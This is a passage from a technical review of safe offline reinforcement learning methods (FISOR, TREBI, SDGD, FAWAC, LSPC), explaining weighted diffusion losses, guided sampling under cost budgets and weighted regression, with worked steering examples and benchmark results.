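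A Gaussian policy outputs the mean and width of a bell curve and samples its action from it. The best weighted fit matches the mean and variance of the weighted data, which here are 0 and 1, so the curve peaks at straight ahead and 38% of its samples fall in the collision range. The logged drivers went straight only a third of the time, so this policy is more dangerous than they were, even though the weights removed every bad example. A strong preference for one side would move the curve away from the hazard, but at FISOR's temperature of α₁ = 3, weighting one side 99 times as heavily as the other requires a reward advantage gap of about 1.5.

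*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) shows the same failure on a one-step problem with two-dimensional actions. A Gaussian policy misrepresented the target distribution at every temperature tested, while reweighted samples from a diffusion model matched it. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* had already proposed diffusion models as policies, arguing that the usual policy classes are too limited and can produce highly suboptimal controllers.

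### Adding noise and removing it

Training a diffusion policy starts by spoiling a logged action a with noise:

$$x_k = m_k\,a + \sigma_k\,z .$$

Here z is a random vector drawn from a standard normal distribution, and k is the noise level, from 1 to K. As k rises, m_k falls from near 1 toward 0 and σ_k rises from near 0 toward 1, so at level K almost nothing of the action remains. A network z_θ predicts z from the noisy action x_k, the state s and the level k, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction. Each training step randomly picks a logged state-action pair, a noise level and a noise vector, and needs only one pass through the network.

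A noise prediction is also an estimate of the clean action, because the formula can be solved for a:

$$\hat a = \frac{x_k - \sigma_k\, z_\theta(x_k, s, k)}{m_k}.$$

The same noisy action could have come from several logged actions, so a network trained with squared error predicts an average of them. If the only candidates are left (−1) and right (+1), and both are equally likely, the average is tanh(m_k x_k/σ_k²). At a heavy noise level, with m_k = 0.3, a noisy steering value of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.16, close to straight ahead. At a light level, with σ_k = 0.1, a value of 0.02 gives 0.96, almost fully right.

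For this reason the sampler removes the noise gradually. It starts from a random vector x_K and repeats

$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-b_k}}\Big(x_k - \frac{b_k}{\sigma_k}\,z_\theta(x_k,s,k)\Big) + \sqrt{b_k}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where b_k is the share of noise that belongs to step k and ε is a small dose of fresh noise. Early steps barely favor either side. Chance then moves the value slightly left or right, the next estimate leans further the same way, and the sample ends near −1 or +1. Over many draws, both sides appear as often as they do in the training data.

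### The weighted loss and its proof

Without weights, the sampler would imitate the behavior policy, including the drivers who went straight. FISOR changes only the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{k,\,z,\,(s,a)\sim \text{log}}\Big[\,w(s,a)\,\big\|z - z_\theta(m_k a + \sigma_k z,\ s,\ k)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Zheng and colleagues prove that a network minimizing this loss samples from π*(a|s) = π_β(a|s)w(s,a)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

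To see why, fix a state and a noise level and drop both from the notation. Let q(x|a) be the probability density of the noisy action x when the clean action was a. The noise that turns a into x is (x − ma)/σ. Under a weighted squared error the best prediction is a weighted mean, so the minimizer is

$$z^*(x) = \frac{\sum_a \pi_\beta(a)\,w(a)\,q(x|a)\,\frac{x-ma}{\sigma}}{\sum_a \pi_\beta(a)\,w(a)\,q(x|a)} .$$

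If the logged actions had come from π*, the best prediction under unweighted training would have the same form, with π*(a) in place of π_β(a)w(a). The two differ only by the factor Z, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Weighted training on the real log therefore has the same best prediction as unweighted training on a log from π*.

The remaining step is standard diffusion theory. Let p(x) = Σ_a π*(a)q(x|a) be the distribution of noisy actions that start from π*. Because q(x|a) is a bell curve centered on ma, its gradient with respect to x is −q(x|a)(x − ma)/σ². It follows that

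$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \frac{\sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\nabla_x q(x|a)}{\sum_a \pi^*(a)\,q(x|a)} = -\frac{z^*(x)}{\sigma}.$$

This gradient, called the *score*, is the only unknown in the equations that reverse the noising process. A network that outputs z* gives the score at every noise level, so running the process in reverse produces samples from π*.

Zheng and colleagues argue in the other direction. They expand the squared error between the network and the score of p, drop the terms that do not contain θ, and collect the rest into the weighted loss. One line of their proof is missing the constant Z, but including it would only scale the whole loss and would not change the minimizer.

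The alternative is to train on the log without weights and steer the sampling steps afterward. Exact steering requires the gradient of log E[w(s,a) | x_k], where the expectation is the average weight of all the clean actions that could have produced the noisy action x_k. This takes a second network trained on noisy actions at every noise level, which Zheng and colleagues wanted to avoid because such networks are hard to train and add their own errors. The weighted loss also never differentiates w, so its abrupt drop to zero at Q_h = 0 causes no difficulty. However, changing the temperature or using a stricter safety signal requires training the diffusion model again, whereas a steered model could keep its original network.

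### What "exact" means

Zheng and colleagues describe the result as exact, which holds only if the weights are correct, the logged data and network capacity are unlimited, and the sampler reverses the noise accurately.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that w is correct, so the ideal network reproduces all of the safety critic's mistakes. Capping the weights also changes the target slightly, because all actions whose weights would exceed a cap get the same weight.

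Unlimited capacity helps only if the data are also unlimited. In a log with continuous coordinates, states rarely repeat. If a state appears only once, both sums in the formula for z* have a single term and the weight cancels. A network flexible enough to memorize the log would then reproduce the recorded action equally well whether its weight was 0.03 or 100. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues warn that highly expressive models can raise the likelihood of every training point regardless of its weight. In practice, weights have an effect because a real network has to share its capacity among neighboring states, so fitting one example can worsen the fit to another.

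An example with zero weight avoids this problem because it drops out of the loss. FISOR's rule for infeasible states is more vulnerable to it because the exponential weight never reaches zero. If the only logged action near an unavoidable crash is to accelerate, and that action has a safety advantage of 0.7, its weight is 0.03. A network that memorizes the data would still accelerate.

A network's limited capacity creates a different distortion. The constant Z varies from state to state, and the proof can ignore it only because an unlimited network can fit each state separately. A real network fits heavily weighted states first. Suppose 20 of the 2,048 examples in a training batch have a weight of 150 and the rest have a weight of 1. Those 20 supply about 60% of the total weight, and the training signal is roughly as noisy as it would be with only 56 equally weighted examples.

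The last condition is that sampling uses enough steps. In the final step, the formula reduces to the estimate â plus a little noise, and â is an average. If the sample is still almost exactly between left and right then, even a perfect noise predictor gives an action close to straight ahead. This almost never happens with many small steps, but FISOR uses only five.

### Zero weight does not mean zero probability

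Giving the straight-ahead examples zero weight has the same effect as deleting them from the log. The loss doesn't penalize going straight ahead, so the controller may still do it, depending on how the network interpolates between the remaining examples.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this gap directly in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They drew 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves centered on 1, 2 and 3, trained a diffusion model with 1,000 noise steps on them, and generated 100 million samples. Some samples fell between the peaks, where the training set had no data. When they moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between it and the second peak. More training data and more sampling steps also reduced the number of stray samples. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 peaks, stray samples lay only between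 nearest neighbors.

They traced the cause to the score. Between separate peaks, the true score changes almost abruptly at low noise levels, but the network learns a smoother version. In the steering example, at σ_k = 0.1, the correct estimate swings from −0.96 to 0.96 while the noisy value moves only from −0.02 to 0.02. A network that spreads this swing over a wider range of noisy values outputs intermediate steering angles for values in that range, and those angles hit the hazard.

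FISOR is at a disadvantage compared with this experiment because it uses five denoising steps instead of 1,000 and has few examples for any one state. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often their network generates actions that its own safety critic rejects, so the size of the effect on the benchmark is unknown. Aithal and colleagues also found that stray samples fluctuate more than others in the last denoising steps. In synthetic tests, filtering on that fluctuation removed over 95% of the stray samples and kept 96% of the valid ones. But a five-step sampler leaves little fluctuation to measure. FISOR instead relies on its safety critic, drawing 16 actions and executing the one with the lowest Q_h.

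### Who used the weighted loss first

*Efficient Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) derives a weighted noise-prediction loss in a different way. Weighted behavior cloning normally maximizes the weighted log-probability of the logged actions, but that probability cannot be computed directly for a diffusion model. The paper replaces it with a known lower bound, which turns the objective into a squared noise error multiplied by the weight and by a factor that depends on the noise level. Most of the reported results come from a simpler variant that applies the weight to the squared distance between the logged action and the estimate â, and that performed about equally well.

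That derivation shows that the loss improves a bound on the weighted likelihood, but not which distribution the trained model samples from. FISOR's theorem identifies that distribution for any nonnegative weight, including one that is zero for some actions. The mathematics is short because a weighted average over the logged data equals an average over π* up to a constant. FISOR's safety argument depends on this result because that argument concerns which actions the policy can take.

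Zheng and colleagues also list IDQL among the earlier users of the weighted loss, but Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, who developed IDQL, only tested that loss and did not adopt it. IDQL trains the diffusion model without weights, draws many actions and uses the reward critic to choose among them. When they weighted the loss and drew a single action, the results were usually worse than IDQL's, and they concluded that weighting was unnecessary. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly groups IDQL with the methods that select among samples, and the work of Kang and colleagues with those that reweight the loss. FISOR does both, but its ablations do not include an unweighted diffusion model with the same selection step, so they do not show how much the weights contribute beyond selection.

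In *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2025) proved a similar theorem for flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries random noise to data. Their weights are exponentials, so they can be very small but never zero. They claim the first energy-guided diffusion model that needs no auxiliary network, although FISOR's theorem of January 2024 already covers the diffusion case. Their result for flow matching is new, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the formal basis for training a guided flow without a separate guidance model. Their loss also divides each weight by the average weight. If that average were taken separately for each state, the division would remove the imbalance between states that FISOR's loss permits.

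*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policy* (2025) uses the same type of exponentially weighted loss in online learning. It draws the noisy action first and computes a clean action from it, so training does not need logged actions from a good policy.

### Settings and the Gaussian ablation

FISOR takes its diffusion network from IDQL. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that a plain network, trained on two-dimensional test data, generated many points far from any training example. Larger batches and more capacity helped, but many outliers remained. They got fewer by combining a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input, with layer normalization, which keeps the internal signals at a steady scale. They worried that a critic would misjudge outliers, and FISOR's selection step would favor any whose Q_h is underestimated.

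Zheng and colleagues train the diffusion model on batches of 2,048 examples and the critics on batches of 256, at a learning rate of 0.0003 throughout. The diffusion model has five noise levels, and the evidence for so few is mixed. On D4RL, a benchmark that scores reward alone, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues got their best results with five levels and slightly worse results with more, but they needed 50 on their two-dimensional test data. They suggest that control data may contain less noise but leave the question open. Kang and colleagues trained with 1,000 levels on D4RL and used a faster solver to sample in 15 steps. They found that more levels could improve performance. Neither group measured safety violations, so their results don't show whether five levels are enough to keep samples out of a narrow unsafe gap.

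To test whether diffusion matters for safety, Zheng and colleagues replaced the diffusion policy with a Gaussian one on six SafetyGymnasium car tasks. The normalized costs, with a limit of 1, were as follows:

| Task | Gaussian policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| CarButton2 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| CarPush1 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| CarPush2 | 4.45 | 0.89 |
| CarGoal1 | 2.71 | 0.83 |
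| CarGoal2 | 2.82 | 0.33 |

The Gaussian version exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, and its normalized cost averaged 2.27, compared with 0.53 for diffusion. On CarPush2, with a cost limit of 10, its cost was about 44 per episode, compared with about 9 for diffusion. Zheng and colleagues attribute the higher costs to the Gaussian policy's poor fit to the data both inside and outside the feasible region.

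The result goes in the same direction on every task and agrees with the steering example, but it is less clear that separate safe actions on either side of a hazard are the cause. The comparison omits rewards, so the Gaussian policy may have been driving more aggressively. Zheng and colleagues also do not describe its network or say whether it chose among 16 candidates, and a smaller network or a missing selection step could explain part of the difference. Removing the training in infeasible states was worse on average than using the Gaussian policy, but the Gaussian policy was worse on both pushing tasks.

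## Guiding a diffusion model during sampling: TREBI and SDGD

FISOR's weights build the safety rule into the diffusion model, so changing the rule requires retraining. A guided model trains on the whole log, including unsafe runs, and guidance steers each sample during generation, so the operator can change the safety limit between decisions. TREBI and SDGD generate plans covering many steps instead of single actions. They limit a plan's total cost without checking whether each state is feasible.

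### Adding a gradient to each denoising step

Let q(x) be the distribution of the logged data and let the *energy* E(x) be a number that is low for desirable samples. The target is

$$p(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{-E(x)},$$

which is FISOR's target with e^(−E) in place of the weight. An ordinary denoising step follows the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy samples. Guidance adds a second gradient that points toward lower energy.

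The difficulty is that E describes clean samples, while the sampler spends most of its time on noisy ones. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which gradient to add. Let q_k and p_k be the distributions that result from adding noise of level k to samples from q and p. Then

$$p_k(x) \propto \sum_{x_0} q(x_0)\,e^{-E(x_0)}\,q(x|x_0) = q_k(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-E(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_k = x\big],$$

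where the expectation runs over all the clean samples x₀ that could have produced x. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

$$\nabla \log p_k(x) = \nabla \log q_k(x) - \nabla E_k(x), \qquad E_k(x) = -\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-E(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_k = x\big].$$

The trained diffusion model supplies the score of q_k. The energy E_k differs at every noise level because the set of plausible clean samples changes with the noise, so a network has to learn E_k for all levels.

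Many earlier methods trained that network to predict E(x₀) from the noisy sample with a squared error. Such a network learns the average energy, and the average of E is not the same as −log of the average of e^(−E). Suppose a noisy steering value came from hard right, with energy 0, with probability p, and otherwise from hard left, with energy 5. The exact energy is −log(p + (1−p)e⁻⁵), and the average is 5(1−p). When p is 0.01, the gradient of the average pulls toward the right about twelve times too weakly. When p is 0.5, it pulls two and a half times too strongly. Guidance of this kind is therefore weakest for samples that are almost certainly heading the wrong way. (Lu and colleagues print the inequality between the two energies the wrong way round; the average is the larger one.)

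*Diffusion posterior sampling* avoids training an extra network by evaluating E at the model's estimate of the clean sample. This estimate averages the clean actions that could have produced the noisy one. If a noisy action is equally likely to have come from a safe swerve to the left or right of a hazard, the average points straight at the hazard, so the method penalizes the noisy action even though both swerves are safe.

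### Contrastive energy prediction

Lu and colleagues train the network f by comparison. They take B clean samples, add noise of the same level k to each, and minimize

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{e^{-E(x_0^i)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(x_0^j)}}\;\log \frac{e^{-f(x_k^i,\,k)}}{\sum_j e^{-f(x_k^j,\,k)}} .$$

The first fraction is a label computed from the clean samples. For one hard-left sample and one hard-right sample, the labels are 0.7% and 99.3%. The second fraction is the network's prediction of that label from the noisy versions. Many clean samples can produce the same noisy one, and averaging their e^(−E) terms gives exactly the expectation inside E_k. Comparing samples determines f only up to a constant, which is enough because guidance uses only the gradient of f.

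The proof of exactness applies to labels without the denominator and assumes unlimited data and network capacity. Dividing by the sum keeps training stable but introduces a bias that shrinks as B grows. The comparison also needs several actions for each state, but an offline log of continuous states usually has only one. Lu and colleagues therefore use actions generated by the diffusion model they have already trained. In their two-dimensional tests, the contrastive method came closer to the target than the squared-error and shortcut methods, especially under strong guidance.

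### Why a hard limit suits gradients badly

A cost budget b corresponds to an energy that is zero for every plan whose total cost C is at most b and infinite for every other plan. The gradient of this energy is zero for plans within the budget. The energy is infinite for all plans over the budget, so it gives no direction for bringing them back within it.

In theory, noise removes this problem. For a budget, the exact energy E_k becomes −log P(C ≤ b | x_k), the negative log-probability that the noisy plan came from a clean plan within budget. It is finite and smooth wherever a plan within budget could have produced the noisy one. The average energy is infinite if there is any chance that the clean plan was over budget, so a method that trains its guidance with squared error, which learns this average, has to replace the infinite penalty with a finite one.

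### TREBI: planning under a cost budget

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, introduced TREBI for settings where the budget changes from one use to the next. Their main example is an advertising platform on which each advertiser sets a different target. TREBI looks for a distribution over trajectories ξ, sequences of states and actions, that solves

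$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}[R(\xi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\xi\sim p}\big(C(\xi)\le b\big)=1, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\beta)\le\epsilon .$$

R(ξ) and C(ξ) are the trajectory's total reward and cost, and p_β is the distribution of logged trajectories. The budget applies to every trajectory, so it is stricter than a limit on the average cost. Zheng and colleagues still class TREBI as a soft-constraint method, and any budget above zero permits some violations.

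A solution exists if the share of logged trajectories within budget is at least e^(−ε). It is

$$p^*(\xi) \propto p_\beta(\xi)\,e^{\alpha R(\xi)}\cdot\mathbf{1}\big(C(\xi)\le b\big),$$

which resembles FISOR's rule for feasible states, with whole trajectories in place of actions and a budget in place of the test on Q_h. In theory α depends on ε and b, but Lin and colleagues fix it at 0.1.

To make guidance possible, TREBI subtracts n·max(C(ξ) − b, 0) from the reward instead of forbidding trajectories over budget. The gradient added at each denoising step is then

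$$g = \begin{cases}\alpha\,\nabla R(\xi_k) & \text{if } C(\xi_k)\le b,\\[3pt] \alpha\,\big(\nabla R(\xi_k) - n\,\nabla C(\xi_k)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Going over budget by one unit is worthwhile only if it brings more than n units of reward. With α = 0.1 and n = 100, the setting for most tasks, a trajectory keeps 0.005% of its original weight if it exceeds the budget by 1, and 37% if it exceeds it by 0.1. A larger n enforces the limit more tightly, but when Lin and colleagues raised it to 10,000 on a pendulum task, both reward and constraint satisfaction got worse, which they attribute to the loss of smoothness.

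At every step of an episode, TREBI:

1. observes the state and starts from a random trajectory;
2. removes noise step by step, shifting each step by g times the variance of that step's noise and resetting the plan's first state to the observed one;
3. executes the first action and subtracts its cost from the remaining budget.

TREBI generates several trajectories this way and takes the action from the within-budget trajectory with the highest predicted reward. If the vehicle has a budget of 10 and incurs a cost of 3, the next plan can have a total cost of at most 7. With a discount factor below 1, TREBI also divides the remaining budget by that factor, so that it is discounted relative to the new starting time.

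Lin and colleagues train the networks for R and C with squared error, so the guidance is inexact in the way Lu and colleagues describe. Suppose a noisy plan is equally likely to have come from a plan with cost 0 or one with cost 16. The network for C predicts the average, 8. If the budget is 10, TREBI then follows only the reward gradient, even though the original plan has a 50% chance of being over budget.

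### What TREBI's error bound covers

Lin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a trajectory drawn from p* satisfies

$$C(\xi) \le b + \sum_{t=0}^{L} \frac{\gamma^t\,\kappa_\delta}{\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}},$$

where L is the last time step, N(s, a) counts how often the log contains that state-action pair, and κ_δ is a constant that depends on how noisy the logged costs are. The proof adds up the error of the estimated cost at each step. If a plan has 100 steps, each pair appears 100 times, and κ_δ and γ are 1, the extra term is 10. A budget of 10 then guarantees only a cost of at most 20, and halving the extra term takes four times as much data. In continuous spaces most pairs appear once, which makes the bound very loose.

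The bound also assumes exact samples from p*, so it does not cover the finite penalty n or errors in the guidance. It does not account for chance either. Suppose nine of ten logged attempts to overtake on a blind bend succeed and one ends in a collision. Removing the collision trajectory leaves only successes, so a model of the remaining trajectories treats overtaking as safe. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among trajectories is equivalent to choosing a policy only when transitions are deterministic. Their separate bound on the return includes a term for this mismatch, proportional to √(Lε/2), but their bound on cost does not.

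TREBI kept nearly every trajectory within budget on the simulated hopping and walking tasks when the budget was at least 60% of what an unconstrained planner uses. On some of those tasks, no method in the comparison met budgets of 20% or 40%, even on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that the logs contained too few trajectories with low budget use. TREBI's formulation requires the constraint to hold with probability one, but in a ten-day trial on a real advertising platform, 14.7% of its trajectories violated the constraint, compared with 18.7% to 22.9% for the other methods.

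### SDGD: conditioning on the limit

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the same target distribution as TREBI in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but do not use a cost gradient. On several DSRL tasks, they found that the guidance networks used to compute such gradients predicted costs that correlated weakly and erratically with the true costs. Some of this weakness is unavoidable because a heavily noised plan contains little information about its cost, but it still matters for TREBI, which uses these predictions to decide when to apply the cost gradient.

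Their method, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), gives the cost limit l to the diffusion model as an input. For each logged trajectory they compute the total cost and use it to construct this input, so that the model learns the score of plans whose cost is at most l. The same network also learns the score s(ξ, ∅) of all plans, with no limit given. *Classifier-free guidance* combines the two:

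$$s_{\text{safe}} = s(\xi_k,\varnothing) + (1+\omega)\big[s(\xi_k,l) - s(\xi_k,\varnothing)\big].$$

If the network has learned both scores correctly, then by Bayes' rule the difference in brackets is the gradient of log P(C ≤ l | ξ_k), which is the exact guidance for a hard budget. SDGD obtains it without differentiating a cost or choosing a penalty n. With ω = 0, the sampler reproduces logged behavior that stayed within the limit. A larger ω pushes harder toward plans within the limit, but the samples no longer exactly follow the distribution of that logged behavior.

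Reward enters through a gradient, α∇R(ξ_k), from a network that predicts a plan's return.

### Relabeling the reward

The reward gradient can undo the effect of the cost condition. When the logged trajectories with the highest return also have high cost, following the reward gradient raises the cost too, which Chen and colleagues call reward-induced cost drift.

The formula of Lu and colleagues suggests that exact reward guidance under a budget would average e^(αR) only over the clean plans that stay within the budget. SDGD's predictor learns from all plans, so its gradient also steers sampling toward plans that are rewarding because they exceed the budget.

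Chen and colleagues respond by changing the target of the reward predictor. SDGD executes only the first f steps of a plan before it plans again. A cost in those steps is final, while later planning may still avoid a cost further ahead. Let u(ξ) be 1 if the plan has any cost in its first f steps and 0 otherwise. The predictor learns

$$\hat R(\xi) = R(\xi) - \rho\,u(\xi), \qquad \rho > \frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})(1-\gamma^{L})}{1-\gamma},$$

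where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest logged rewards per step and L is the length of a plan. The bound on ρ ensures that every plan with an early cost ranks below every plan without one. For plans of 32 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99, ρ has to exceed 55.

They call this *feasible trajectory relabeling*, but "feasible" means only that the first f steps are free of cost. In the earlier braking example, the vehicle three meters from the hazard has one second before it crosses the edge. If f covers half a second, its plan counts as feasible although a collision is certain. The penalty is also the same for every cost limit, so the reward guidance discourages early costs even when the limit is high.

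To analyze the effect, Chen and colleagues start two samplers from the same random noise, one guided by R and the other by the relabeled reward. A small extra gradient shifts the finished plan roughly in proportion to that gradient. The change in cost depends on how far the shift points along ∇C. One sampler adds ∇R and the other ∇R − ρ∇u, so ∇R cancels when the two are compared:

$$C_{\text{relabeled}} - C_{\text{raw}} \approx -\,\eta\,\rho\,A, \qquad A = \int \kappa_k\,\big\langle \nabla C(\xi_k),\,\nabla u(\xi_k)\big\rangle\,dk .$$

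Here η > 0 is the strength of the guidance, κ_k collects the sampler's own scaling factors, and the integral runs over the denoising process. A is positive if avoiding early costs also lowers the total cost. If A is at least Γ > 0 with probability 1 − δ, and the neglected terms contribute at most ε̄, then with the same probability

$$C_{\text{relabeled}} \le C_{\text{raw}} - \eta\rho\Gamma + \bar\epsilon .$$

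This comparison of two samplers does not show that either stays within the limit. The approximation also needs small gradients and a smooth version of u, but ρ is deliberately larger than any possible difference in return. The condition on A is plausible because early costs are part of the total, but it could fail when a plan avoids a small cost now by accepting a larger one later.

### SDGD's ablations

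In the experiments, stronger reward guidance without relabeling raised the return but exceeded the cost limit, while SDGD with relabeling stayed within it. A larger f made the controller more cautious. Removing the cost condition caused violations, and removing the reward gradient lowered the return.

Chen and colleagues also tested SDGD with the two roles swapped, using a gradient for cost and conditioning for reward. The swapped version exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks, with normalized costs from 1.11 to 9.38, compared with 0.03 to 0.63 for SDGD. This is the most direct evidence that conditioning handles a limit better than a gradient does, but it covers only five of the benchmark's 38 tasks.

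On the driving tasks, they varied the strength of both kinds of guidance. The weakest and strongest reward guidance gave these scores:

| Strength of cost condition (ω) | Return, weak reward guidance | Normalized cost, weak reward guidance | Return, strong reward guidance | Normalized cost, strong reward guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
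| 4 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Only one of the 16 combinations tested exceeded the limit. However, cost rose with stronger reward guidance at every ω, so relabeling reduces the drift but does not remove it. At ω = 8, strong reward guidance even lowered the return.

### Flexibility, strictness and speed

A single SDGD model handled limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks, and earned more reward as the limit rose. In another test, Chen and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 3 to 10 within one episode, and the cost stayed below the current limit. FISOR has no adjustable limit. TREBI's diffusion model doesn't take a budget as input, so its guidance rule can use any budget. SDGD instead learns how to respond to the limit from the logged data, so it has few examples to learn from when the limit is lower than the cost of almost every logged trajectory.

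That weakness matters most when the limit is zero, which would make the cost budget a hard constraint. Even a zero budget would not identify the states from which a violation is unavoidable, and neither method has a separate rule for recovering from them. Like TREBI, SDGD also has the problem of learning from trajectories that may have stayed within the limit only by chance.

Planning is also slow. On the same type of graphics card, Chen and colleagues measured 2.1 decisions per second for SDGD and 1.1 for TREBI. At four meters per second, a vehicle travels 1.9 meters between decisions with SDGD and 3.6 with TREBI, so the vehicle that had to start braking within one meter would have to rely on an earlier plan. Executing several actions from each plan reduces the computation, and on one running task Lin and colleagues replanned every four steps with only a slight loss of reward and few extra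 violations. But the controller then reacts later to anything unexpected.

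## Weighted regression with a cost term: FAWAC and LSPC

FAWAC and LSPC weight logged actions during training, as FISOR does, but they measure safety by expected future cost instead of the worst violation. FAWAC combines reward and cost in one weight. LSPC first learns to generate low-cost actions and then searches them for high-reward ones.

FAWAC and LSPC both use a *cost advantage*, A_c = Q_c − V_c. Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future costs after taking action a in state s, and V_c(s) is the corresponding value of the state. A positive A_c means the action's expected cost is higher than the state's value.

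### FAWAC: one exponent for reward and cost

The cost of a new controller depends on the states it will visit, while the log covers the states that earlier controllers visited. A standard identity relates the two:

$$V_c^{\pi}(s_0) = V_c^{\pi_\beta}(s_0) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

with A_c measured under the behavior policy π_β. The new controller therefore stays within a cost limit l if its average A_c in every state is at most (1 − γ)(l − V_c^{π_β}(s₀)). With γ = 0.99, a limit of 10 and a logged cost of 8, the allowance is 0.02 per step. If the logged cost is 12, the new controller has to choose actions with an average A_c of −0.02 or less.

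*FAWAC* bases its policy update on feasibility conditions derived for offline datasets. A condition on A_c suits offline learning because critics can estimate A_c from logged actions.

Adding a bound on the average A_c to the problem of maximizing A_r near the log, and setting the derivative to zero as for FISOR, gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \nu A_c(s,a)}{\mu}\Big),$$

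where ν ≥ 0 is the price of cost and μ again sets how far the policy may move from the log. This solution is *non-parametric*: it assigns a weight to each logged action and involves no policy network. FAWAC then projects it onto a network π_θ. Minimizing the divergence D_KL(π*‖π_θ) is the same as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\Big[e^{(A_r-\nu A_c)/\mu}\,\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\Big],$$

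apart from a normalizing factor for each state, because the rest of the divergence does not contain θ. The result is weighted behavior cloning with a cost term in the exponent.

The projection can break a constraint that π* satisfies, as the Gaussian policy did in the steering example.

### Logs full of tempting examples

*FAWAC* calls a dataset *tempting* when most of its trajectories earn high reward but are unsafe, and includes a separate strategy for it. The joint weight shows why such datasets are difficult.

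Suppose the logged actions in a state are driving fast and driving slowly. Driving fast has A_r = 1 and A_c = 0.3 relative to driving slowly, and 1/μ is 3. If the two are equally common, the coefficient on A_c must be about 8.4 to reduce the fast action's share of the policy to 1%. If 95% of the logged actions are fast, the coefficient must be about 11.7, because the weight multiplies the action's frequency in the log. A coefficient that is large enough for one dataset can therefore be too small for another with the same vehicle and hazards.

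A higher penalty also makes the network learn mostly from a smaller part of the data. In the second log, nearly all the weight falls on the 5% of actions that are slow.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints (LSPC). Its policy is a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE).

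An autoencoder has two networks, an *encoder* that turns an input into a code z and a *decoder* that reconstructs the input from z. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and training keeps that distribution close to a standard normal. After training, the decoder can therefore turn a random draw from the standard normal into a new sample. The conditional version also gives both networks context, which here is the state.

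For a logged pair (s, a), training maximizes

$$J(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|s,a)}\big[\log p(a|s,z)\big] - k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where q is the encoder and p the decoder. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the codes near the standard normal. With k = 1, J is a lower bound on the log-probability of the action. Koirala and colleagues set k to 0.5.

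LSPC generates an action with one pass through the decoder, while FISOR takes five denoising steps. LSPC restricts actions by limiting the codes that the policy may use. It does not compress them in the usual sense, because the code has 32 coordinates and the vehicle's action has only two.

### Learning safe actions, then rewarding ones

LSPC multiplies J by a weight that depends only on cost:

$$w_c(s,a) = e^{-\lambda A_c(s,a)}, \qquad \lambda = 2 .$$

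The decoder therefore learns to produce mostly low-cost actions. Koirala and colleagues call the resulting policy LSPC-S. At run time, the policy draws codes only from a region around zero (with a width setting of 0.25) to keep unusual codes from producing unfamiliar actions.

LSPC's exponential weight never reaches zero, but on some tasks, mainly the MetaDrive driving tasks, Koirala and colleagues set it to zero when a cost value exceeds 0.02. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per violation, this excludes actions with more than a 2% chance of a violation at the next step, and states from which a violation within about 390 steps is unavoidable. This cut-off relies on a cost critic that is accurate to within a few hundredths, and Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy difficult to achieve on the vehicle problem.

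A second encoder, μ(z|s), then learns which codes bring the most reward. It sees only the state and minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\Big[e^{\zeta A_r(s,a)}\,\log p(a|s,z)\Big], \qquad z\sim\mu(z|s),\quad \zeta = 2,$$

while the decoder's parameters stay fixed. A squashing function confines every coordinate of z to the range from −ε to ε. This policy, LSPC-O, is the one that Koirala and colleagues recommend for reward. They use ε = 0.25 on most tasks and 0.6 on the BulletSafetyGym tasks other than AntRun.

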